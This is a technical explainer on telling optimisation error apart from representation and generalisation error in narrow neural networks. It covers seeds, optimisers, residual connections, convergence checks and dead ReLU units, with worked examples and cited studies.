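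$$u = \text{ReLU}(N + c - 2), \qquad v = \text{ReLU}(N + 0.1c - 3), \qquad y = \text{ReLU}(u - 10v).$$

The unit $u$ is positive when enough cells are alive, and $v$ cancels it when there are too many. A live cell with three live neighbours has $u = 2$ and $v = 0.1$, so $y = 1$ and the cell survives. With four live neighbours, $u = 3$ and $v = 1.1$, so $u - 10v$ is negative and $y = 0$. The output unit turns these values into probabilities that are off by about two parts in a billion. The lowest loss this network can reach is therefore practically zero, so any loss in a trained copy is optimisation error.

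Some tasks also have a known minimum loss. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on strings of 16 random bits followed by 16 parity bits, each computed from three of the random bits. The model never has to predict the first bit, and no model can predict the other 15 random bits better than chance, so the average loss cannot fall below 15/32 × ln 2, or 0.325. Each parity bit the model has not learned adds about 0.022, so a loss of 0.41 would mean about four had not been learned.

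When no solution or floor is known, a run can only be compared with the best of many restarts. *KVSculpt* (2026), which compresses the keys and values that a language model stores for earlier text, judged its optimiser against the best of 100 random restarts. A single run came within 2 to 8 per cent of that result, and *KVSculpt* concludes that the optimisation problem is essentially solved. This conclusion is reasonable but not certain, because 100 restarts of one method can all miss the same better solution.

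### Training for longer

If the loss is still falling when a run ends, the obvious next step is to train for longer. Bian and Xie (2026), in *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization*, show that a short run can be misleading. They attached small networks with one hidden layer to a solver that minimises a function without access to its derivatives. The network learns to approximate the function and suggests points to try, and the solver keeps a point only if it lowers the real function's value. They trained the networks with Adam, a popular form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight.

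On 13 test problems with eight variables, they tried widths of 8, 24, 48 and 96. After 300 training iterations, every width solved 6 problems, the same number as the solver without a network. After 900 iterations, widths of 24, 48 and 96 solved 8, 9 and 9 problems respectively. Someone who had widened the networks without training them longer would have seen no change in the number solved, and might well have concluded that the networks didn't help.

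A difference of two or three problems is small, and it measures the solver's success rather than the training loss. But the results on the full benchmark of 117 cases differ in the same direction. The solver alone handled 67 cases, the solver with the undertrained network handled 75, and the solver with a network twice as wide and trained for 900 iterations handled 84. Bian and Xie had used the undertrained network throughout an earlier version of their paper. Extra depth did not help in a separate comparison, where networks with two hidden layers solved 97 cases and networks with one solved 101.

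A loss curve can flatten before training has finished. In the parity experiment of Baherwani and colleagues, the loss stayed level for long stretches and dropped sharply each time the model learned another output bit. One of these drops came between steps 2,500 and 3,000. When they added the correct pattern directly to the attention scores, so that the model no longer had to discover which bits to look at, it learned the task almost at once. So the model had been able to represent the answer all along, and during the plateaus it was still searching for the right bits.

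Similar jumps occur in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints for ten seeds at each size. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten models learned to continue a repeated sequence within the 143,000 training steps, but at very different times. At smaller sizes, some models did not learn it in that time, and it is unclear whether more steps would have helped.

The learning rate, or step size $\eta$, needs its own search. Bibin and Dereventsov (2024), in *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning*, tried seven rates from 0.0001 to 0.1 on a 23-weight Game of Life network, which omits the final output unit, with 100 runs at each rate. Adam did best at 0.001 with ReLU units but at 0.03 when the first layer used tanh, an S-shaped activation, so a rate copied from a slightly different network can be wrong by a factor of 30. The Adagrad optimiser did best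 with ReLU at 0.1, the highest rate tried, so a higher rate might have done better.

### Repeating the run from other seeds

Springer and Kenyon trained 64 copies of each network from different random weights. Every run used Adam and one million random 32 × 32 boards, with the share of live cells varying at random from board to board. They counted a run as a success only if the network learned the rule perfectly.

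Of the 64 copies of the 25-weight network, 3 (4.7 per cent) succeeded, although with so few successes the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 13 per cent. The experiments also included wider networks, and networks that had to predict the board several steps ahead. For $n$ steps, the minimal network stacks $n$ copies of the first two layers, so an exact solution also exists for the multi-step task.

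| Steps ahead | Successes at minimal width | Width needed for more than half to succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 of 64 | 3 times minimal |
| 2 | 0 of 64 | 4 times minimal |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 0 of 64 | more than 24 times minimal, the widest tested |

The width multiples understate the growth in the number of parameters. *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics* (Ahmed and Davis, 2026) gives 69 parameters for the threefold network, which is three times 23, but the layer sizes imply 85. The first layer has 60, because each of its six filters has nine weights and a bias. The next layer has 21, because each of its three units has six weights and a bias. The output unit has three weights and a bias, which adds four. The middle layer grows with the square of the width, because its number of inputs and its number of units both grow in proportion to the width. By the same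 count, a three-step network at 24 times the minimal width has about 24,900 parameters, compared with 71 for the network that solves the task exactly.

The results for three or more steps are harder to interpret. All runs had the same one million boards, and the successful ones took longer as the number of steps grew, so some of the failures may have needed more training. Oddly, wide networks did better at four steps than at three, which Springer and Kenyon suggest may be due to noise or a quirk of the data.

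One experiment tested how much depends on the starting weights by slightly changing the initial weights of a successful 25-weight run and training 128 copies. Flipping the sign of one random weight made about 20 per cent of the copies fail, and flipping four to six made more than half fail. Adding a random number between −0.25 and 0.25 to the weights made about 36 per cent fail. These altered starts still failed far less often than fresh random ones, which fail about 95 per cent of the time.

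Flipping the sign of one weight in the finished solution did much more damage. About 90 per cent of the copies then failed to find a solution again, even though 24 of their 25 weights were right. Being close to a solution is evidently not enough if one weight has the wrong sign. The |x| network has the same weakness in a simpler form, since its weights never change sign during training.

The training data also affected how often training succeeded. When Springer and Kenyon fixed the share of live cells at 35 per cent on every board, 14 per cent of the minimal networks succeeded, about twice the rate with 40 per cent live cells and three times the rate with 30 per cent. The exact solution fits every possible board, and the network can represent it whatever the training data, so the change in data must have made the solution easier to find.

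They suspect that the best density is about 38 per cent, where a cell is most likely to be alive on the next step, because such boards contain more of the patterns that produce live cells. That may explain why very sparse and very crowded boards are bad for training, but it hardly explains the sharp peak, since the chance of a live cell is about 37 per cent at a density of 35 per cent and 36 per cent at 40 per cent. With 128 runs per density, the gap between 14 and 7 per cent could also be partly luck.

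Springer and Kenyon read these results as support for the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that large networks train well because some small part of them starts with lucky weights. The more immediate lesson for diagnosis is that even ten runs would probably have missed the solution.

The average over seeds can be misleading too. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers and tested them on longer numbers than any in the training data. At many sizes the accuracies fell into two groups, one high and one low. As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from low to high, while the mean rose more gradually. Some runs succeeded with only three layers, or with two attention heads per layer when only the width varied, well below the sizes at which most seeds succeeded. Someone who trained only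 one network at each size would probably have overestimated how large a network the task needs.

These failures are not optimisation errors in the sense used here, because the networks had converged on their training data and failed only on longer inputs. Zhao and colleagues found that the training losses of language models across 80 seeds formed a distribution with one smooth peak. A narrow network's training losses may or may not split into groups, so it is best to plot every run. If they do split, the useful numbers are the share of runs in the low-loss group, the typical loss in that group, and the lowest loss of any run, which becomes the new $L_0$.

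### Comparing with a smaller network inside the larger one

A larger network can compute the same function as a smaller one it contains, because its extra layers can pass their inputs on unchanged and its extra units can have output weights of zero. If the larger network ends with a higher training loss than the smaller one, its optimisation error is at least the difference.

The best-known use of this argument is in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). At the time, people expected deeper image classifiers to be better. The main known obstacle was that gradients shrank or exploded as they passed through many layers, and this had largely been solved by careful initialisation and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. But when He and colleagues trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers on the ImageNet photographs, the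 deeper one had the higher training error throughout training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, a plain network of 56 layers also had a higher training error than one of 20, and one of 110 layers had an error above 60 per cent.

The 34-layer network's higher training error rules out overfitting. Representation error is not the cause either, because the 34-layer network can represent every function the 18-layer one can. He and colleagues also checked that the gradients had not vanished, and found that training for three times as many iterations did not remove the problem. They conjectured that deep plain networks converge extremely slowly.

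To fix this, they added each block's input to its output, so that a block computes $F(x) + x$ instead of $F(x)$. Training can then make a block pass its input on unchanged just by pushing the block's weights towards zero. These shortcuts reversed the order without adding any parameters. The error on ImageNet's validation images was as follows.

| Layers | Plain network | Residual network |
| --- | --- | --- |
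| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The 34-layer residual network also had a considerably lower training error than the 18-layer one, so the improvement came from better optimisation.

A follow-up, *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019), repeated the comparison on simplified networks with ten random initialisations each. Going from 32 to 44 layers raised the plain networks' training loss from 0.13 to 0.46, but the residual networks' loss only from 0.055 to 0.083. Part of the plain networks' increase may be due to slower training, because the 44-layer plain network would train only at a tenth of the learning rate used for the others and all the networks had the same number of epochs.

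None of these networks was especially narrow, but the same check works at any width, and the deeper width-2 regression networks described earlier also fail it. The check can show that training fell short but cannot rule it out, because both networks may still be far from their best even when the larger one has the lower loss. When the larger network has the higher loss, the next step that takes the least work is to copy the smaller network's trained weights into it, set the extra parts so that they don't change the output, and continue training.

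### Changing the optimiser

Changing the optimiser sometimes makes a large difference. *KVSculpt* normally uses L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the loss from past gradients and so handles long, narrow valleys better. With Adam instead, the error on the same problem was 17 to 95 times higher. If the paper had also used Adam for its 100 restarts, the lowest error among them might have seemed to be the lowest achievable.

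Switching optimisers does not always help. *Warped Numerical Calabi-Yau Metrics* (2026) fits a geometric quantity from string theory with a network of two hidden layers of 32 units. After 30 epochs of Adam, 40 epochs of L-BFGS left the loss nearly unchanged, though each L-BFGS epoch took four times as much computation as an Adam epoch. This does not prove that the network had reached its lowest loss, because L-BFGS began where Adam had stopped, and a method that only moves downhill will usually stay in the same valley. Training from scratch with the new optimiser is therefore a better test of whether a lower loss is possible, although switching at the end is a good way to check whether the first optimiser was merely slow.

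Bibin and Dereventsov compared ten optimisers on the Game of Life, each with 100 runs at its best learning rate. On random boards, the success rate with ReLU units ranged from 3 per cent for Adafactor and Ftrl to 24 per cent for Adam. With tanh in the first layer, it ranged from 47 per cent for Ftrl to 92 per cent for Adafactor, so Adafactor was among the worst optimisers with ReLU but the best with tanh. Most of the smaller differences, such as 24 per cent for Adam and 21 per cent for Nadam, are well within the noise of 100 runs.

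The tanh network also shows why the loss and the number of correct answers should be considered separately. Bibin and Dereventsov's hand-set tanh weights classify every cell correctly but leave a small squared error, whereas ReLU units can reduce the error to exactly zero. The tanh network was still much easier to train than the ReLU network.

No optimiser trained the ReLU network successfully in more than about a quarter of runs, and the collapsed networks that Lu and colleagues trained on |x| failed under every optimiser they tried. A failure can therefore be optimisation error even if it persists when the optimiser is changed. Researchers can also wrongly attribute the effects of one optimiser to the architecture. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) argues that the optimiser affects a model's effective expressivity, meaning the functions that training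 can reach, and that comparing architectures theoretically can lead to the wrong choice of model.

### Checking whether training has stopped

The usual way to tell whether a run has converged or is still moving very slowly is to measure the size of the gradient over the whole training set. The gradient of a single batch won't show this, because it is rarely zero even at a minimum. If the full gradient is clearly above zero but the loss has stopped falling, the step size is probably wrong, and a lower learning rate or a second-order method such as L-BFGS may help.

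A tiny gradient is harder to interpret. In *MLPGradientFlow*, Brea, Martinelli and colleagues (2023) trained small student networks on labels from teachers that were no wider than the students, so a loss of zero was always possible. They followed the gradient accurately for 10,000 steps, then applied up to 300,000 steps of Newton's method, which uses the exact curvature. Almost 20 per cent of the runs had still not fully converged. Some of these had tiny gradients but were probably still on their way to a global minimum.

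Many of these runs had losses below 10⁻¹⁶, which is effectively zero. The distinction matters more when the loss is high. In that case, Brea and colleagues' advice to switch to Newton's method or a close relative after an initial phase is sensible for networks of up to a few thousand parameters. For larger networks, the full curvature takes too much computation.

The curvature also helps to classify the stopping point. If the loss curves downwards in some direction, the point is a saddle, and a small push in that direction will lower the loss. If it curves upwards in every direction and the gradient is zero, the point is a local minimum. Often the curvature is close to zero, and then neither conclusion is safe. Recording the size of the weights also helps, because *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) describes routes along which the loss falls extremely slowly while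 some output weights grow without limit. Without careful inspection, these routes look like ordinary flat minima.

Knowing that a network has reached an exact local minimum is not enough to identify which error caused its loss, as the example of the two |x| networks with the same loss showed, so it is still necessary to compare runs.

### Choosing the next test

| Symptom | Likely error | Next test |
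| --- | --- | --- |
| Training loss near the best known value, test loss much higher | Generalisation | Train on more data |
| Loss still falling at the end | Optimisation | Train at least three times longer |
| Loss jumps about or blows up | Optimisation | Lower the learning rate |
| Some seeds end far below the others | Optimisation | Run more seeds and use the lowest loss as the new benchmark |
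| Higher training loss than a smaller network it contains | Optimisation | Start from the smaller network's weights |
| Loss flat and gradient tiny | Unclear | Try new seeds, then another optimiser |
| All seeds and optimisers end at the same high loss | Probably representation | Look for a hand-set solution, or train a wider network and shrink it |

Simply training a wider network is not enough in the last case, because extra width can reduce both representation and optimisation error.

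The weight the last row deserves depends on the number of seeds. If each run succeeds with probability 5 per cent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ runs is $1 - 0.95^k$. This chance reaches 95 per cent at 59 runs and 99 per cent at 90. With only ten runs, there is a 60 per cent chance that all of them fail. Ahmed and Davis had no successes in 16 runs of the minimal ReLU network. At a true rate of 5 per cent, that would happen 44 per cent of the time, so their result is consistent with Springer and Kenyon's 3 in 64.

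These numbers are for detecting that success is possible. If a change to the training procedure raises the success rate from 5 to 10 per cent, it takes about 430 runs of each version to have the usual 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. That many runs is practical for a network with 25 weights.

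## When the split gives a misleading answer

The three errors always add up to the total error, but in several common situations the individual terms are misleading. For instance, a large generalisation error may depend on an arbitrary choice, and a large optimisation error may be harmless or even useful.

### Several best fits

The sum compares the trained network with $f_n$, the function with the lowest training loss. Bottou and Bousquet assume for simplicity that there is only one such function. An over-parameterised network often has many, and they can differ widely on new data.

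The width-2 network for |x| can illustrate this when trained on only three examples with noise-free labels. With probability 1/4, all three inputs have the same sign. Suppose they are positive. Any network with the correct right-hand slope, $a = 1$, then has zero training loss, whatever its left-hand slope $b$. If the two weights start with opposite signs, gradient descent corrects the positive weight but never moves the negative one, because no example activates its unit. The run ends with $b$ close to 0 and an excess test loss of 1/6.

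Which error is to blame depends on which of the perfect fits serves as $f_n$.

| Left-hand slope of $f_n$ | Generalisation error | Optimisation error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.167 |
| 0 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.667 | −0.5 |

All three rows follow the definition. The middle row is the most useful, because nothing in the training data favours $b = 1$ over $b = 0$. A few negative examples would therefore help, but a better optimiser would not.

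*The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020) discusses a more realistic case, in which a deep convolutional network and its fully connected counterpart both reach almost zero training error on images, but the convolutional network has lower test error. A fully connected layer can copy a convolutional layer of the same size by setting the weights outside each patch to zero. So the fully connected network can fit the training images almost perfectly in at least two ways, and ordinary training finds the one with higher test error.

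The simplest way round the problem is to measure the shortfall on training loss, because the lowest training loss is a single number even though many functions may reach it. In the example with three positive inputs, the training shortfall is zero in every row. Another option is to choose the reference by a rule, such as taking the perfect fit with the smallest weights. Under that rule the reference here is $b = 0$, so the whole error counts as due to the shortage of data.

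Sometimes the choice hardly matters. *Achieving Small Test Error in Mildly Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Liang, Sun and Srikant, 2021) studies ReLU networks with one hidden layer and yes-or-no labels. It adds a penalty on the squared weights, with a slightly different strength for each unit, and requires more units than training examples. Under these conditions, if some ReLU network separates most of the data by a clear margin, every local minimum of the penalised loss has a small test error. The proof shows that at least one unit is inactive at any local minimum. If the fit were poor, a small change to that unit would lower the loss, so the point would not be a minimum.

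Their formula guarantees a training error of at most 4 per cent on 10,000 examples that such a network separates completely with a margin of 0.5, using logistic loss and a penalty strength of about 100. But the guarantee requires 10,001 hidden units, so it does not apply to narrow networks.

### Negative optimisation error

Optimisation error can be negative when measured on test loss, because the best fit to the training data also fits some of its noise. In the earlier example with 100 noisy examples of |x|, each fitted slope typically missed the true value of 1 by about 0.12. Suppose the best fit on the right has a slope of 1.12. Gradient descent starts with a slope near 0, so it passes through 1 on its way to 1.12. If training stops there, the right side has no excess test loss, whereas the best fit has an excess of 0.12²/6, or 0.0024. The optimisation error on the right is therefore −0.0024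 on test loss. On training loss it is about +0.0024, because the slope is still short of the value that best fits the noisy labels.

If the noise had instead pulled the best slope down to 0.88, stopping early would have made things worse. Nobody knows the true slope in a real problem, so people measure the loss on separate validation data during training and keep the weights with the lowest loss.

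Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, observed the same conflict between training and test loss in larger networks. They used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 50 units, a convolutional network, a recurrent network and an autoencoder, which compresses each image and reconstructs it. They trained each network on 50,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, from 75 random initialisations with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in batches of 64 and from another 75 with L-BFGS on the whole training set. For each optimiser they kept the 48 runs with the lowest training loss.

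L-BFGS reached a much lower training loss than SGD in all four networks. The two optimisers had similar test losses at the best stopping point, but with further training the L-BFGS test loss rose sharply in every network except the autoencoder. If we take the final L-BFGS weights as a stand-in for $f_n$, the early-stopped SGD solutions in the other three networks have a positive optimisation error on training loss and a negative one on test loss.

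The test losses are slightly too low, because Yu and Morozov used the test images to choose the stopping point. They did this for both optimisers, so it probably does not explain the result of the comparison.

A negative term can also hide a real training problem. If a run gets stuck at a poor solution but also avoids fitting some noise, the two effects partly cancel on test loss. Measuring the term on training loss leaves out the benefit, so it shows the failure more clearly.

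### Less exact training on a fixed budget

Optimisation error can also be a sensible economy. Bottou and Bousquet treat learning as a choice of three things: the class of functions $F$, the number of examples $n$ and the tolerance $\rho$ on the training loss. The aim is

$$\min_{F,\,n,\,\rho} \; (\text{representation} + \text{generalisation} + \text{optimisation error}) \quad \text{subject to } n \leq n_{\max}, \; T \leq T_{\max},$$

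where $T$ is the computing time. They call a problem small-scale if the supply of examples is the limit. There is then time to make $\rho$ tiny, and only the other two errors matter. In a large-scale problem, time runs out first, and every extra step spent on precision is a step not spent on new examples.

For a model with $p$ weights trained on $n$ examples, a simple bound on the sum of generalisation and optimisation error is a constant times $\rho + \sqrt{p/n}$. With 100 weights and 10,000 examples, the square root is 0.1. Cutting $\rho$ from 0.001 to 0.000001 would barely change the total, while using four times as many examples would halve the square root.

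They then compared several algorithms, including these two. Here $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the loss, $\nu$ measures the noise in the gradients, and $\alpha$, between 1/2 and 1, describes how quickly generalisation error falls with more data. The formulas omit constant factors.

| | Gradient descent | SGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examples used per step | $n$ | 1 |
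| Steps to reach tolerance $\rho$ | $\kappa \log(1/\rho)$ | $\nu\kappa^2/\rho$ |
| Time to bring test loss within about $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in $F$ | $p^2\kappa\,\varepsilon^{-1/\alpha}\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$ | $p\,\nu\kappa^2/\varepsilon$ |

Suppose there are a million examples, $\kappa$ and $\nu$ are both 10, and the omitted constants are 1. To reach a tolerance of 0.001, gradient descent takes 69 steps and computes 69 million single-example gradients, while SGD computes only one million. For a tolerance of one billionth, gradient descent computes 207 million and SGD computes a trillion. SGD is therefore much worse at finding an exact minimum.

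The last row matters more for learning. If $\alpha = 1/2$, halving $\varepsilon$ more than quadruples the time for gradient descent but only doubles it for SGD. If $\alpha = 1$, their times differ only by constant and logarithmic factors. Bottou and Bousquet conclude that stochastic methods give the best test performance on large-scale problems despite being the worst optimisers. A second-order version of SGD removes the factor $\kappa^2$, but each step then takes time proportional to $p^2$ instead of $p$.

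These results are asymptotic upper bounds, and they assume a model that is linear in its weights with a convex loss. Such a loss has a single minimum, so more time always reduces the optimisation error. This is not true of a narrow network that is stuck. More steps would not help the |x| network, so accepting its higher loss saves no useful time. Bottou and Bousquet's argument justifies accepting a high training loss only if the loss was still falling when training stopped.

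### Different optimisers, different solutions

The split reduces each solution to one number, but two solutions with the same loss can differ in other ways. Yu and Morozov searched for low-loss paths between 300 random pairs of solutions in each set. Except in the autoencoder, the highest loss along the path was lower for SGD pairs than for L-BFGS pairs, even when both came from early stopping. The L-BFGS weights were also more spread out. Yu and Morozov infer that SGD finds broad, connected regions and L-BFGS finds deeper, more isolated minima.

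Only L-BFGS used curvature and only SGD used small random batches, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered. Distances between weights are also an imperfect guide to differences in behaviour, because reordering a network's hidden units can move the weights a long way without changing its output.

*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* gives an example in which the choice of optimiser changes the trained network's behaviour. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues trained a small network on three tasks in sequence, each using MNIST digits with the pixels shuffled differently. They compared SGD, AdamW (a version of Adam) and Shampoo, whose step for each weight also depends on the gradients of other weights. All three started from the same weights, and the researchers tuned each one separately. After the third task, the networks trained with Shampoo had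 the best average accuracy across the tasks, mainly because they had forgotten less of the earlier ones. Splitting the loss on the last task alone would not show this advantage.

Slower optimisation can be deliberate. The same paper describes an optimiser that multiplies each weight's gradient by a power of that weight's size. Small weights hardly move, so many stay near zero and are easy to delete afterwards. Convergence is slower and needs careful tuning, but someone who wants a sparse network may accept that. Pascanu and colleagues concede that changing how the model expresses its weights could achieve the same effects, and they describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to new methods.

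One argument for judging networks by the functions that training can reach is that a recurrent network may be able to express a function even though the gradient vanishes along every route to it. But it would be a mistake to redefine $F$ as the set of reachable functions. If both weights of the |x| network start positive, gradient descent can reach only functions that are zero for negative $x$. The loss of 1/6 would then count as representation error and would seem to call for a larger network, although retraining with a new seed is often enough.

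### Data that the network sees only once

If training uses each example only once, the distinction between optimisation and generalisation largely disappears. Each batch is new, so its loss before the update is an unbiased estimate of the test loss, and each step follows an estimate of the test loss's gradient. With no fixed training set to fit, taking more steps means using more data, and the only error besides representation error is the gap between the current test loss and the lowest test loss the network could reach.

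Batch size seems to matter less for the kind of solution found when each training example appears only once. In experiments on image and language data under this condition, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues found in *Beyond Implicit Bias* that small batches did not lead to better solutions, and that their only benefit was that each step took less computation. If SGD's noise favours solutions that generalise better, that effect may therefore depend on training repeatedly on the same examples.

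*The Deep Bootstrap Framework* turns single-pass training into another way to split the test error. It compares the real run, which reuses a finite training set, with an imaginary run that takes the same number of steps but always receives fresh examples:

test error of the real run = test error of the fresh-data run + gap between the two

This is also an exact identity, and it does not involve $f_n$, so it avoids the problem of several best fits. If the gap is small, a network that learns quickly from fresh data will also do well after training on a finite sample. In the paper's test of this on synthetic images, networks that made 100 passes over 50,000 images had test errors close to those of networks that made one pass over 5 million. The evidence comes from image classifiers and applies up to about the point where the real run has fitted its training data. After that, the fresh-data run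 can keep improving while the real run has little left to learn.

However, the first term combines representation error with optimisation error, so this split is unsuitable for the main question about narrow networks. For the noisy |x| problem, the excess test losses at the end of training divide as follows.

| | Fresh-data run | Gap | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Width 1 | 0.167 | 0.0025 | 0.169 |
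| Width 2, stuck | 0.167 | 0.0025 | 0.169 |
| Width 2, successful | 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The first two rows are identical, although one network is too small and the other only needs a new seed. The small gap correctly indicates that more data would hardly help either.

### Exact sums and upper bounds

Some theoretical papers also list three errors but add up upper limits on them, and the limits can be far larger than the errors themselves. Beck, Jentzen and Kuckuck (2020), in *Full error analysis for the training of deep neural networks*, proved such a bound for a very simple training method. It draws $K$ random settings of the weights, keeps the one with the lowest training loss and takes no gradient steps. With $M$ training examples, the probability that the average absolute error exceeds $\varepsilon$ is at most

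$$\exp\left(-K (c\tau)^{-\tau p}\varepsilon^{2p}\right) + 2\exp\left(p \ln\left((c\tau)^{\tau}\varepsilon^{-2}\right) - \frac{\varepsilon^4 M}{c}\right).$$

Here $\tau$ sets both the width and the number of layers, $p$ is the number of parameters and $c$ is a constant. The first term covers optimisation error and shrinks with more random draws, while the second covers generalisation error and shrinks with more examples. Representation error enters through a condition on network size, $\tau \geq 2d(2dL/\varepsilon + 2)^d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $L$ is the steepest slope of the target.

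The function |x| on [−1, 1] satisfies the theorem's assumptions, with $d = L = 1$. For an average error of at most 0.1, the condition gives $\tau = 44$, which means 42 hidden layers of 44 units and 81,313 parameters. The factor $\varepsilon^{2p}$ alone raises the number of random draws to about $10^{162{,}626}$. But two units can represent |x| exactly, and gradient descent finds the right weights in half of its runs.

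Beck and colleagues say that their rate is far from optimal. They aimed to cover all three sources of error in one proof, and the bound does that. But the largest term in an upper bound need not correspond to the largest actual error, so it should not guide the choice between a wider network, more data and another seed. The terms of a bound like this also cannot be negative, so they cannot represent the benefit of early stopping.

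### The version for narrow networks

For a narrow network that cannot fit its training data, the split is least ambiguous when it is made on training loss. The shortfall is never negative, and it is the same whichever best fit is used as the reference. At width 1, for example, the two best fits to |x| are quite different functions, but a run that ends at either has no optimisation error.

Training loss and test loss are also less likely to rank two runs differently when there are many more examples than weights. Suppose the two losses differ by at most $g$ for every function the network can compute. Then two functions with the same training loss differ by at most $2g$ in test loss, and a run whose training loss is more than $2g$ below another's must also have a lower test loss.

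The 25-weight Game of Life network is trained on a million boards, so $g$ should be very small at any reasonable weight size. The fully connected network that Yu and Morozov trained has 42,200 weights for 50,000 images, so the same reasoning gives little assurance that $g$ is small, even though the hidden layers have only 50 units each. Before putting effort into optimising such a network, it is worth checking on validation data whether runs with lower training loss also predict better.

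## Dead units and weights that grow without limit

Dead units and weights that grow without limit, as well as ordinary local minima, can keep a narrow network's training loss too high. A ReLU unit can output zero for every training example, after which gradient descent cannot change it. In networks with smooth activations, two units can become nearly identical while their output weights grow without limit, and the loss keeps falling, but more and more slowly.

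### How a ReLU unit dies

Let $z = w \cdot x + b$ be the weighted sum inside a ReLU unit, and let $a$ be the unit's output weight. For one example, the gradients of the loss $\ell$ are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = \delta\, a\, \text{ReLU}'(z)\, x, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = \delta\, a\, \text{ReLU}'(z), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a} = \delta\, \text{ReLU}(z).$$

Here $\delta$ measures how the loss responds to the unit's contribution. The derivative ReLU′(z) is 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative. A unit is dead if z is negative on every training example, because all three gradients are then zero, however large the error is.

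A dead unit in the first hidden layer stays dead under plain gradient descent, because its inputs are the data, which do not change. A dead unit in a later layer can recover if the outputs of live units below it change. But if a whole layer is dead, no gradient reaches the layers below, so their parameters cannot change. The layers above receive zeros for every example, so the network's output does not depend on its input.

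Training can still adjust the biases above the dead layer, so the network settles on the best constant. Lu and colleagues proved that this constant is the mean label for squared error and the median label for absolute error. They also proved that if the inputs fill a connected region and the weights come from a continuous distribution, a ReLU network with constant output has a dead layer with probability one.

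Dead units were common in the small networks that Dommel and Wegner trained. With one hidden layer of width 2, only one network in ten still had both units alive at the end of training. At depth 8, every unit was either dead or positive on all the data. A unit that is always positive acts as a linear function, so these networks could compute only linear functions on the data.

With five inputs and 20 layers of width 5, the last hidden layer was completely dead in most of the ten networks. One of them had a training loss of 0.0028. The target was again the squared distance from the centre of a ball. Its variance over points spread evenly through a five-dimensional ball of that size is also 0.0028, so the network had learned only the target's average.

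### How width and depth change the odds

Most initialisation schemes draw each weight from a distribution that is symmetric around zero and set the biases to zero. For any given nonzero input, z is then equally likely to be positive or negative, so all $N$ units in a layer output zero with probability $2^{-N}$. If at least one unit is positive, the next layer has the same chance of failing. Over $H$ hidden layers this gives

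$$P(\text{all zeros for this input}) = 1 - (1 - 2^{-N})^H.$$

A network is dead only if this happens for every input, so the formula is an upper bound on the chance of starting dead.

| Width | Upper bound with 9 hidden layers | Most hidden layers that keep the bound below 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 92% | none |
| 3 | 70% | none |
| 5 | 25% | none |
| 10 | 0.9% | 10 |
| 15 | 0.03% | 329 |

Each extra unit per layer roughly doubles how deep a network can be without a high risk of starting dead. Networks of ordinary width therefore almost never start dead, while very narrow, deep ones usually do.

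*Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) calls the set of inputs that a layer maps to zero its dead set. For a layer with as many units as inputs and zero biases, this set is typically a convex cone with its tip at the origin. The layer is dead only if all the inputs it receives from the layer below, rather than just one, fall inside the cone. If the input is a single number, the first layer cannot be dead, because $wx$ is positive on one side of zero.

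For networks of width 2 with one input, Lu and colleagues found the exact probability of starting dead. They listed the 16 combinations of units active on each side of zero and calculated the chance of moving from one combination to another when the network gains a layer. With nine hidden layers, such a network has an 87 per cent chance of starting dead. Another 10 per cent of networks respond on only one side of zero, and about 2 per cent respond on both.

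One pass over the data shows whether a network is dead, so an obvious remedy is to redraw the weights. *A Weight Initialization Based on the Linear Product Structure for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that, under its own initialization method, the chance of a dead start goes to zero as the number of redraws grows. With ordinary symmetric weights and the 87 per cent chance of a dead start given above, the chance that 35 draws are all dead would be below 1 per cent. But a live network isn't guaranteed a good start, because about four in five of them would respond on only one side of zero.

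### The collapse experiments

The 87 per cent figure is close to the roughly 90 per cent of runs that collapsed when Lu and colleagues trained ten-layer networks of width 2 on |x|. Most of those runs had probably failed before the first training step, which would explain why the choice of optimiser made no difference. It would also explain why three initialisation schemes gave the same result, since all three are symmetric.

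In a few of the failed runs, the output was constant on only part of the range, at the mean of the target over that part, and fitted |x| elsewhere. The gradient is zero at these solutions too.

Lu and colleagues saw the same two outcomes with a smooth wave, x sin(5x), and with a function that jumps at zero and has a small ripple. It is unclear how much of the loss in these cases was optimisation error, because nobody knows how well ten layers of width 2 can fit such functions. Their test with two inputs and two outputs is more informative, because one hidden layer of four units can represent the target, |x₁ + x₂| and |x₁ − x₂|, exactly. Ten-layer networks of width 4 still collapsed with what Lu and colleagues call very high probability.

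By the formula above, a network with width 4 and nine hidden layers has at most a 44 per cent chance of starting dead. If "very high" means most runs, some of these networks must have died during training.

When Lu and colleagues replaced squared error with absolute error, the networks collapsed to the median instead of the mean. They also tested several remedies:

| Remedy | Result | Likely reason |
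| --- | --- | --- |
| Batch normalisation | Worked | Subtracting the batch average makes z positive on some examples |
| SELU, an activation that is not flat below zero | Worked | Negative values still carry a gradient |
| Weight normalisation | Failed | It only re-expresses the same weight vectors |
| Dropout, which switches off random units during training | Failed | It adds more zeros |
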